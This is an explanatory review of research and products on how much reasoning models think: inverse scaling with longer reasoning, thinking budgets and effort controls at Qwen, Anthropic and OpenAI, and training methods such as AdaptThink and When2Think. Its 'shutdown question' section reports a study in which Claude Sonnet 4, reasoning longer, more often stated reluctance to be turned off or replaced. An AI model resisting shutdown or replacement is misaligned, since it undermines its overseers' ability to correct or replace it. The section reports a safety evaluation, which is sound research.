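# Adaptive and hybrid thinking: letting reasoning models decide when and how much to think

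## When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule rewards the successful attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Language models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. Thinking tokens make up the reasoning, and generating them takes time and money.

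Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The term covers several methods. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes lengthening a single line of reasoning from sampling many complete answers and voting on them, and from searching over partial answers. This section concerns only the first, which is measured in thinking tokens. Longer reasoning usually helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that reasoning systems do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning models as improving with larger thinking budgets (limits on thinking tokens).

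Longer reasoning does not always improve an answer. Overthinking is reasoning more than a question needs, and underthinking is reasoning less than it needs. Overthinking is wasteful if the answer stays right and harmful if it becomes wrong. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the difference. This difference matters a good deal for two recent kinds of product: hybrid models, which can answer with or without a reasoning block, and models with adaptive thinking, which decide for each request whether to think and for how long. Both can reduce wasteful overthinking by thinking less about easy questions. Preventing harmful overthinking is harder, because the model has to stop in time, or not start, on the specific questions where more thinking would make its answer wrong.

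The main evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy on some questions comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), whose title is the researchers' name for this pattern. They built tasks meant to provoke it and tested nine models on them: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 from Anthropic; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI; and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

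### Three ways to vary the length

In the controlled condition, the researchers asked for a set amount of reasoning. They prompted the Claude and open-weight models with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a keyword such as "think harder", and an instruction in capital letters to use the whole budget. OpenAI's models have no such budget, so the researchers used their built-in effort levels (low, medium and high). Where possible, they also tested models with no reasoning, by switching off Claude's thinking or giving the open-weight models an empty reasoning block. Larger requests produced longer reasoning, though not in proportion. Every question appears under every setting, so hard questions aren't concentrated at the long end of the graph.

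Telling a model to spend 16,384 tokens on a trivial question might itself suggest that the question is not trivial. The natural condition avoids this problem by asking for step-by-step thinking without mentioning length. The researchers drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each question contributes one answer to each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison.

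Differences in how each attempt went do not cancel out. A model that makes a mistake may write more because it is struggling to find the answer, so a long trace (the written record of the reasoning) may be a result of the model's difficulty rather than the cause. The natural condition is therefore correlational.

Another condition, called "cautioned", gave the model a budget of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and a note that it need not use them all. This is much closer to an ordinary token limit.

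### Counting to two

The simplest task is to count two things. In Gema and colleagues' example, you have an apple and an orange, a friend gives you a riddle saying there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and the question is how many fruits you have. The answer is 2, as it is for all 2,500 questions of this type. The probability is a distractor, meaning irrelevant material that looks relevant. Each prompt contained one to five distractors.

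Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% of these right with little or no reasoning and about 85–90% as its reasoning grew, in both the controlled and the natural condition. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest in the natural condition, but it showed no such drop when the researchers set the budget. The two Qwen models also got worse as their natural reasoning grew longer, but improved as the requested length increased. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect throughout, perhaps partly because it wrote much less reasoning on this task than Opus 4 or R1.

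One of Opus 4's traces shows this failure. The prompt mentions a board game and a video game, then adds a 13% probability that they are imported, a 61% probability about who gave them, and a friend's opinions that there are unlikely to be more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. With thinking off, Opus 4 answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it reached 2 more than once but returned to the percentages each time, and it took the word "calculate" as a sign of a harder problem. Its final answer was 26, which is 13 times 2 and also fits the friend's irrelevant opinions because it is even and below 38.

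The model had already reached the right answer but kept reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes research consistent with this, in which models carry internal signals of whether an answer is correct but make poor use of them to check themselves early, and long, unproductive loops follow.

Not every distractor has this effect. When snippets of Python code replaced the probabilities, Opus 4's accuracy fell to around 80% in the controlled condition, while o3 improved with more reasoning, though from a lower level than Opus 4's. Remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at most. The whole difference may be that a model can calculate with a friend's estimate of 61% but not with a remark about the essence of an apple.

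Letting the models stop reasoning early helped only a little. In this cautioned condition, all three Claude models still lost accuracy on the numerical distractors, though Opus 4 lost less on the Python version than when it was told to use its full reasoning budget.

OpenAI's o3 had a different weakness, which appeared when Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous puzzles. One variant states that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models whose reasoning the researchers could read would identify the Birthday Paradox and try to solve it. In the controlled condition, adding distractors raised o3's accuracy. Gema and colleagues infer that the distractors hid the familiar framing, so o3 answered the question actually asked. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the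 accuracy pattern alone because OpenAI does not expose o3's reasoning. On these questions, o3's accuracy held fairly steady across natural reasoning lengths, so longer reasoning seems neither to cause the mistake nor to correct it. Opus 4 and R1 did get worse on the same questions as they reasoned for longer.

### Student grades and logic puzzles

The counting questions are close to trick questions. Gema and colleagues also tested a task nearer to ordinary use, in which models predicted students' grades, from 0 to 10, using a public dataset that listed each student's hours of study, sleep, exercise and socialising, plus stress level and gender. Study hours are by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As the reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study hours and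 more on sleep and stress.

One student reported 6.2 hours of study, 6.4 hours of sleep and 9 hours of physical activity a day, and had a real grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longer traces, the model focuses on exhaustion. This reasoning is plausible, and a human tutor might well say the same, but it is a worse guide to grades than the model's first guess.

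This result is less consistent across models than the counting result. In the controlled condition, performance declined with longer reasoning for Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, improved for Qwen3-32B, and showed no clear trend for several other models. In the natural condition, most of the curves were flat or noisy. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less when they were told that the budget was optional.

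Worked examples in the prompt reduced the decline much more. When the researchers included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model became more accurate, and the decline with length largely disappeared for all but o3-mini. The traces suggest that the examples helped because the model looked for the most similar student among them and started from that student's grade. But when the data was altered so that the examples came from a different group than the student in question, the typical error rose from about 0.2 grade points to more than 1.2, and no amount of reasoning reduced it.

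The most interesting difference between conditions appeared on the logic puzzles, a set of 200 "zebra puzzles". In each, between five and eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite drink and so on, and the solver must work out from dozens of clues who is where. In the natural condition, all nine models were less accurate on their longest answers than on their shortest. In the controlled condition, some models improved with a larger budget, while the accuracy of others fluctuated.

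On one eight-person puzzle, the shortest sampled trace used 6,205 tokens and reached the correct answer, position 8, while the longest used 21,774 tokens and reached position 5. In the short trace, the model first placed the people whose positions were fixed by the clues, then fitted the rest around them. In the long one, it kept running into contradictions, reconsidered correct deductions, and tried many arrangements. The extra length was unnecessary, since the researchers estimate that filling in even the largest grid directly takes about 6,400 tokens.

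Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking on these puzzles when they set their own reasoning length than when they are given an external budget. That would count against adaptive thinking, which leaves the length to the model, but I don't think the comparison supports the conclusion. Getting stuck on a logic puzzle makes an attempt long, so plotting accuracy against self-chosen length puts the stuck attempts at the long end. Budgets that researchers assign in advance don't sort attempts this way. To show that self-chosen length is worse, one would need to compare a model's overall accuracy when it chooses the length with its overall accuracy at each fixed budget, rather than measure how accuracy declines across attempts ranked by length.

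### Symptom or cause

Other experiments address this question, with mixed results. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds, as in the natural condition, that among answers to one question, shorter traces are more often right. But the share of steps that belong to failed approaches predicts correctness better than length does. When the researchers removed the failed branches from traces, accuracy rose substantially. So an early wrong turn uses up tokens and also biases what the model writes next. On this account, failed attempts cause the damage, and length is mostly a proxy for how much failed reasoning a trace contains.

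Hägele and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the inverse-scaling study, found a case where natural reasoning length barely affected accuracy. They took many answers to each question in GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test, and split them at the median length for that question. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were more scattered, with the model giving different wrong answers on different tries.

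Caldarella and colleagues measured how a model's answer changes within a single reasoning trace. They cut the trace after every step, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and recorded the first point at which the answer was correct. They count any reasoning after that point as wasteful if the final answer is still correct and as harmful if it is not. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 55.8% at its normal length and would have scored 77.9% had it stopped at the first correct point.

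That 22-point gap is an upper bound, and probably a generous one. Finding the stopping point requires the answer key, which a real system wouldn't have. Traces on this test also averaged about 125 steps, which gives a model so many chances at a multiple-choice question that some of the "first correct" answers must be lucky. On questions with images, however, Caldarella and colleagues found that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the reverse of what guessing would produce. They also tried a stopping rule that needs no answer key, ending the reasoning of several image-reading models once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. Length fell by about half, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 64.3%.

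The best evidence that length itself does harm remains the Claude result on the counting questions. The researchers set the reasoning length, and accuracy fell as they increased it, even when they stopped telling the model to use every token. R1's fall from 70% to 30% is larger but much weaker evidence of cause, because it appeared only when the answers were ranked by length after they were generated. Later work that uses the same five-sample ranking has the same weakness, including *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which found a decline on every benchmark once the prompts contained distractors.

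### The shutdown question

Gema and colleagues also ran 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant behaviour, in the controlled condition only. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions such as whether the model would mind if its developers turned it off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71–72% for R1.

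Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the matter and deny any such preference. With a large reasoning budget, it expressed reluctance and concern. In one trace it decided to accept replacement by a better assistant, then kept reasoning "upon deeper reflection" and switched to the other option. The trace that ended in 26 games followed a similar pattern.

The score counts stated preferences on a forced choice, so it doesn't measure factual errors, and in its reasoning traces the model often questions whether the preference is real or simulated. Gema and colleagues singled out this set from 15 because its trends were clear. Most of the others were flat or noisy, and Sonnet 4 was the only model whose answers on this set moved consistently in the worrying direction. The result still supports their practical advice to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths, since a model that passes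 with short reasoning may answer differently with long reasoning.

### Where the decline did not appear

On four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 kept their accuracy at every setting. One of the sets, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant sentences, though easier ones than those in the counting task. The models used fewer than 1,000 thinking tokens on these problems regardless of how many the researchers requested, so the experiment never produced the very long traces that led to errors elsewhere. Gema and colleagues also tried the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Accuracy there mostly held steady or improved with longer reasoning, so larger size and longer reasoning apparently hurt accuracy for different reasons.

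Most of the tasks that showed a decline are synthetic, and the researchers designed them to show it. The researchers suggest that these tasks may understate the problem in messier real settings, but the tasks could as easily overstate it. The researchers do not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter a question of this kind.

The models are also old. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company retired Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 15 June. OpenAI has scheduled o3's shutdown for 11 December 2026. Outside researchers can no longer rerun the Claude experiments through Anthropic's public interface, and the results may not hold for its current models. R1 and the Qwen models are still available to download, but repeating the R1 test exactly would require the compressed, 4-bit version that Gema and colleagues used.

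## How Qwen, Anthropic and OpenAI control the amount of thinking

The settings Gema and colleagues used to vary reasoning length have changed with the models. Current Claude models reject a fixed thinking budget, and several models from Anthropic and OpenAI no longer let developers turn reasoning off. Model makers have used three main controls: an on/off switch for thinking, a thinking budget, and an effort level, which guides how much a model thinks without fixing a token count.

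With a switch or a budget, the user has to guess in advance how much reasoning a question needs. With an effort level, the user sets a general tendency and the model decides how much to think about each request. A router makes the choice itself by assigning each request to a faster or slower model. The makers' documents are the best source on how these controls work and what they are for, but only measured accuracy can show whether the model or router chooses well.

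### Two modes in one Qwen3 model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a family of hybrid models. After the initial training on general text, the team trained the largest versions in four more stages.

The first stage trained the model to write long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science, and removed any that an older model could answer without step-by-step reasoning. An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote candidate solutions, and the team discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. The second stage used reinforcement learning to train the model on 3,995 hard problems. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

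The third stage, thinking mode fusion, added the ability to answer without reasoning. The team trained the model on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. To make the thinking examples, the team had the stage-two model solve the first-stage problems again and kept the good solutions, so that the new training would not weaken its reasoning. The non-thinking examples covered tasks such as coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing and role-play, and each had an empty reasoning block before the answer. A short flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicated the mode. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations, the team inserted flags at random and trained the model to follow the most recent one.

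The fourth stage applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flags. On the team's own test of how well the model follows the user's choice of mode, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth. In describing the four stages, the team doesn't mention teaching the model to judge for itself whether a question needs thinking.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how developers can also set the mode through the chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. When a developer turns thinking off, the template places an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, and the model answers directly after it, as it learned to do in training. The smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four stages and learned both modes by imitating the larger ones.

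### What a budget does

When Qwen3's reasoning reaches the thinking budget set by the user, the software interrupts it and inserts a sentence in the model's voice, ending "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. The Qwen team did not train the model to do this. They attribute the ability to fusion, because a model that can answer after full reasoning and after none can apparently also answer after partial reasoning.

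This differs from the controlled condition in the inverse-scaling study, where the prompt asked the model to reason at a certain length. A cut-off prevents harmful overthinking only if it comes while the model has the right answer, and the user can't know in advance when that will be. In the Qwen team's tests, the largest model's accuracy rose smoothly with its thinking budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. Longer reasoning usually helps in these subjects, so the result is weak evidence about questions where it hurts.

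A small budget can cause underthinking. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested the recent model Qwen-3.8-Flash on 216 rounds of a cooperative game in which teams must act correctly on a bomb that keeps changing. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of rounds with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. With the 4,096-token limit, fewer rounds failed because time ran out than with thinking off (41, down from 75), but more failed because of wrong actions (109, up from 97).

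Some models do need a cut-off. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B never stopped reasoning on some prompts, and so never answered. It therefore tested them with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which it called arbitrary because Qwen publishes no recommended figure for models of this size. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

### Separating the modes and combining them again

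After fusion, Qwen3-32B did slightly worse on hard problems in thinking mode. It scored 83.8 on the 2024 AIME before fusion, 81.9 after it and 81.4 after the final stage. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its score fell from 68.4 to 67.2 and then 65.7. Its GPQA score hardly changed, and its score on the team's own test of spotting questions with false premises rose from 50.4 to 61.3 with fusion. The team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on the hardest ones, and accepted the loss in exchange for versatility. Because the new mode and the broader training data were introduced together, it's unclear from these figures how much of the loss came from having two modes.

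Three months after the release, the team replaced its hybrid approach with separately trained thinking and non-thinking models, so users now controlled thinking by choosing a model. In the announcement of 21 July 2025, quoted in ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, the team said it had decided after talking with users to train the models separately to get the best quality from each. The quoted statement contains no figures. Qwen describes the new thinking model as supporting only thinking mode, with longer reasoning than before, and recommends it for highly complex tasks.

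The separation didn't last either. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models on images and video, lists five Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B as letting users turn thinking on or off. Qwen3.8-27B's prompt also has a line that sets reasoning effort.

The same test shows that turning thinking off can differ from allowing zero thinking tokens. The two settings produce identical prompts for the Qwen3.5 models, but Qwen3.8-27B and several of Google's Gemma models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate in thinking mode with the reasoning left empty than with thinking off. These models seem to respond to the stated mode as well as to the reasoning itself. An experiment that cuts a model off at zero tokens in thinking mode may therefore underestimate how well it answers with thinking off.

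### Claude's move from budgets to effort levels

Anthropic started with a token budget for thinking and later removed it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, let developers turn on "extended thinking" and set its budget. A sample request in Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives the later Claude Sonnet 4 a budget of 10,000 tokens within a total output limit of 16,000.

Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, thinking models up to version 4.5 accept only a fixed thinking budget. The 4.6 models accept either a budget or adaptive thinking, though Anthropic discourages the budget. Models from 4.7 onwards return an error if a request contains a budget.

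According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model in adaptive mode assesses each request and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. It may not reason at all about a simple factual question, but it reasons at length about a multistep mathematics problem. There are five effort levels. At "low", the model keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it for simple tasks. At "medium", it may skip thinking for simple queries, and at "high", it thinks on most requests that would benefit. At "xhigh", it thinks more often and more deeply, and "max" places no limit on the length of its thinking.

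The chosen effort level becomes part of the text that the model receives. Effort therefore resembles Qwen3's flag more than its budget, because it influences the model's behaviour but doesn't interrupt the reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the setting applies to every token in a response, not just the reasoning, and that lower effort also means fewer and terser calls to outside tools. Comparing effort levels therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length, at least on tasks that use tools.

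| Current Claude model | Default effort | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | High | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the thinking before a response, and only at high effort or below |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high effort or below |

Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the off settings in this table and lists several older models on which thinking also can't be turned off: Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. These models can still skip thinking. No effort level guarantees a reasoning block. In a task with many tool calls, the model tends to do most of its reasoning at the start and may skip it on later steps, even at "max".

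Telling a model not to think doesn't always work. A newer version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* reports that, at medium effort and above, Fable 5.2 still thought when instructed to answer without deliberating.

Claude's only hard cap is on total output, which includes the reasoning and the answer. If Claude reaches the cap while still thinking, the response ends, and the answer may be cut short or missing. Qwen3, by contrast, has to answer from partial reasoning when it reaches its thinking budget.

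### OpenAI's effort levels and router

OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini accepted only low, medium and high effort, according to Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide to software that connects to models from several companies. The settings are now none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model accepts all of them. OpenAI says the recent models GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject "none". GPT-6.1 Sol also rejects "minimal" and defaults to medium.

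OpenAI states that its models also adapt at each effort level, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This works much like Anthropic's design, but OpenAI has no separate setting for adaptive thinking. OpenAI's hard limit also covers the reasoning and the visible answer together. The company warns that a model can use all the allowed tokens on reasoning and return no visible answer, and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

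In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model for most questions and a reasoning model for harder ones (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025). The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Paying users could also select the reasoning model directly. OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into a single model.

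OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. The first two are imperfect guides to accuracy, because someone who receives a convincing wrong answer may have no reason to switch. Correctness is the signal that could train a router to keep certain questions away from the reasoning model, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight it gives this signal or how often the router chooses wrongly. Because the router chooses before the reasoning begins, it can prevent harmful overthinking by sending a question to the fast model, but it can't stop the reasoning model from continuing past a correct answer.

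### What the makers report about accuracy

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides to these settings include no results on the tasks from Gema and colleagues' inverse-scaling study. The Qwen team released Qwen3 before that study appeared, so it didn't test the model on them either, but it found that thinking lowered scores on some other tasks. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find information in very long texts, all six Qwen3 models with reported scores for both modes did worse with thinking on. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 89.1 to 84.4 and the largest from 95.0 to 92.2, even though the team had limited thinking to 8,192 tokens. The team suggested that reasoning adds little to a retrieval task and may interfere with it. Thinking also lowered Qwen3-32B's score for writing to a requested length, from 87.3 to 73.5.

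These comparisons show that turning thinking off can avoid a real loss of accuracy, provided the user knows which tasks to turn it off for. In newer models where thinking can't be turned off, avoiding that loss depends on the model's own judgement. The comparisons are only between thinking and not thinking, so they don't show that accuracy keeps falling as reasoning gets longer.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5, it reported that the reasoning model outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 is more efficient, but the two are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter reasoning improved the answers.

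Anthropic acknowledges that "max" can make Opus 4.7 overthink some tasks that require structured output or less intelligence, but it gives no figures. For Fable 5.2, it reports that most of the gain in capability comes by "high" and that gains above that level are uneven. It also warns that at "low", Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when working from long instructions. OpenAI recommends "xhigh" only where a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Both companies leave much of the work of finding the right amount of thinking to their customers.

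### A lower default in Claude Code

The clearest evidence from everyday use is of a model thinking too little. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort had performed slightly worse than high in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks.

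Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it reversed the change, calling it the wrong trade-off. The default effort became high again for most models and xhigh for the newer Opus 4.7.

Two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring. A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning appeared on 26 March, and an instruction to write shorter responses followed on 16 April. But users began complaining about the lower effort setting soon after 4 March, before either change, so reduced effort likely caused at least some of the decline. It's unclear how much, because user complaints don't measure accuracy and Anthropic published no accuracy figures for medium and high effort.

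The default mattered too. Users could choose a higher effort level, but most never did, so in practice Anthropic made the choice for them. In the same account, Anthropic writes that "in general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output", which helps explain why it treated the lower default as a mistake. This is a reasonable rule for programming tasks, but it doesn't help users recognise the exceptions.

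Opus 5.5 defaults to medium again, but this may not bring back the amount of thinking that users complained about, because the levels don't correspond to fixed amounts. For example, Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking in Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and advises developers to test each new model.

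## Training experiments that teach a model when to think

In adaptive products, the model judges whether a request needs thinking. Research groups have published several methods for teaching models to make that judgement. These groups work with open-weight models and give their training rules in full, so readers can check what each rule rewards.

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the simplest of these experiments. It used two small reasoning models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had built by training Qwen models on R1's output. In a pilot test, the 7B model answered 500 competition mathematics problems 16 times with thinking and 16 times without. On the three easiest levels, it was about as accurate without thinking as with it, and on the easiest level it was slightly more accurate without. A model that could recognise such problems would save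 most of its thinking tokens with little loss of accuracy.

### AdaptThink's scoring rule

These models begin each reply inside a reasoning block and close it with a special token before answering. A model skips thinking by producing that token first. The decision whether to think therefore depends on a single token, which reinforcement learning can make more or less likely.

The aim is to skip as often as possible without becoming less accurate than the original model. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a score for each attempt:

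A = δ·1[no thinking] + R − R_ref

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_ref is the original model's average accuracy on the same problem, which the researchers estimated beforehand from 16 answers. The term 1[no thinking] is 1 if the model skipped thinking and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small bonus for skipping it, set to 0.05 in the main experiment.

The starting models always think, so at first there would be no attempts without thinking to score. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token during training, using the closing marker in half of the attempts and a typical opening word such as "Alright" in the other half. The model writes the rest, and after training it chooses the first token too.

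Three invented questions illustrate when the rule favours skipping thinking. Suppose accuracy with thinking equals R_ref, so thinking scores zero on average. The model then learns to skip thinking whenever skipping scores above zero.

| Invented question | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Average score for skipping | Mode the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.03 | Skip |
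| Hard problem | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.25 | Think |
| Question with a distractor | 0.85 | 1.00 | +0.20 | Skip |

On the easy problem, the bonus for skipping thinking outweighs a two-point loss of accuracy, so the rule favours skipping to save tokens. On the distractor question, which resembles the fruit-counting task of Gema and colleagues, the rule would favour skipping even with no bonus, because skipping is more accurate.

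So the rule bases its reward on the measured gap between the two modes, whichever does better, and in principle it could correct harmful thinking. But it can do so only on the kinds of question the model sees in training, or on others to which that training generalizes. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. The model also chooses a mode before it starts reasoning, as GPT-5's router does, so the choice can't stop it from continuing past a right answer.

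### Shorter and more accurate

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and the 2024 AIME. On average, the 1.5B model's responses were 53.0% shorter than before training and its accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher. The 7B model's responses were 40.1% shorter and its accuracy 2.3 points higher. Both models skipped thinking more often on easier sets. The 7B model did so on 99.6% of GSM8K problems, 76.6% of MATH-500 problems and 6.3% of AIME problems.

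The size of the bonus, δ, controls the trade-off between response length and accuracy. With δ at 0.1, the 1.5B model's responses were 64.5% shorter, but accuracy fell by half a point. With δ at zero, responses were 32.8% shorter and accuracy rose by 5.5 points, the largest gain of any setting. Even with no bonus, the model skipped thinking on 70% of GSM8K problems and half of MATH-500 problems.

The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to see whether the training carried over. Both models skipped thinking on about 16% of questions, and their responses were 32–39% shorter. The 7B model's accuracy was nearly unchanged, going from 63.4% to 63.6%. The 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2%, but this gain is hard to interpret. The original 1.5B model scored 20.6% without thinking, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options,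 so it was probably giving some answers in a form the grader couldn't read. Learning to format its answers correctly could account for part of the gain.

### How much of the gain comes from switching?

The original models were more accurate with thinking than without it on all three mathematics sets. The 7B model, for example, scored 87.9% with thinking and 85.1% without it on GSM8K, and 53.5% with thinking and 24.2% without it on AIME. These scores give little support for the idea that AdaptThink got its results by finding the questions where thinking hurts accuracy. Thinking may have hurt on individual problems, but there was no overall inverse scaling.

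Training also improved the models' answers within each mode. On GSM8K, the trained 7B model scored 91.0% while thinking on only 0.4% of the problems. Those few could have added at most 0.4 points, so the model's accuracy without thinking must have risen more than five points above the original model's. This happened because the scoring rule rewards correct answers in both modes as well as the choice between them. Answers with thinking improved too. With δ at zero, the 1.5B model skipped thinking on just 0.2% of its AIME attempts, yet its accuracy there rose from 29.4% to 34.8%.

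For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained models on the same problems with TLMRE, a method that penalises long responses but has the model think every time. Accuracy rose by 2.0 points for the 1.5B model and 1.0 for the 7B, compared with 2.4 and 2.3 points with AdaptThink. Further training can thus produce much of the gain without teaching the model to switch between thinking and not thinking, though TLMRE saved far fewer tokens than AdaptThink.

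Output limits may explain another part. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models, including both of the models AdaptThink started from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from finishing more or fewer answers before the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens, but the original 1.5B model averaged 12,073 tokens per AIME problem, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. A model that writes less would score higher just by finishing more of its answers.

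"No thinking" can also be a misleading label after training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode switched off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained many words such as "wait". When the researchers reset the part of its internal activity that distinguishes thinking mode from non-thinking mode, 75% of the gain disappeared. The model had mostly started thinking again outside the reasoning block. The effect was weak in AdaptThink. Among answers where the 7B model skipped thinking, the share containing such words rose from 0.9% to 4.2%, and average length rose from 341 to 426 tokens.

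Outside researchers who retested the 1.5B AdaptThink model also found that it did worse than the original model on hard problems, scoring 65.2% against 71.0% on the hardest level of MATH-500. This underthinking led them to design a different reward.

### When2Think: learning how long to think

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1.5B starting model and training problems as AdaptThink, and likewise forced the model to think in half of the training attempts and skip thinking in the other half. Unlike AdaptThink, it gives correct answers with thinking a bonus that shrinks as the response gets longer. That bonus is 0.05 × exp(−αT/τ), where T is the length of the response, τ is the original model's average length on that problem, and α is 0.9 times its success rate. A correct answer without thinking gets the full 0.05. Wrong answers get no bonus, whereas AdaptThink gives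 its bonus for skipping thinking even when the answer is wrong.

The formula makes length matter most on easy problems. If the original model always solves a problem, a correct response of the usual length gets a bonus of 0.020, and one of half the length gets 0.032. If the original model solves it only one time in ten, the bonuses are 0.046 and 0.048, so shortening the reasoning adds almost nothing.

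The method also subtracts α from every score, then rescales them across a batch of different problems, so solving a hard problem counts for more than solving an easy one, even if the hard problem's solution is long.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46.0% to 56.0%, and responses became 27.9% shorter. The trained model chose to think on every AIME problem, so switching did not contribute to this result. Shim and colleagues also trained a version without the forced skipping. It scored slightly higher on AIME (57.3%) and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school math problems (86.8% against 85.7%), but used 57% more tokens on GSM-Plus. They conclude that the accuracy comes mainly from the length control and the rescaling, and that practice at skipping reduces token use.

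Even length control may explain only part of the result. DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained on the same problems without the option to skip thinking, solved 58.0% of the AIME problems with even shorter responses. The differences between these AIME scores are small for a test of 30 problems.

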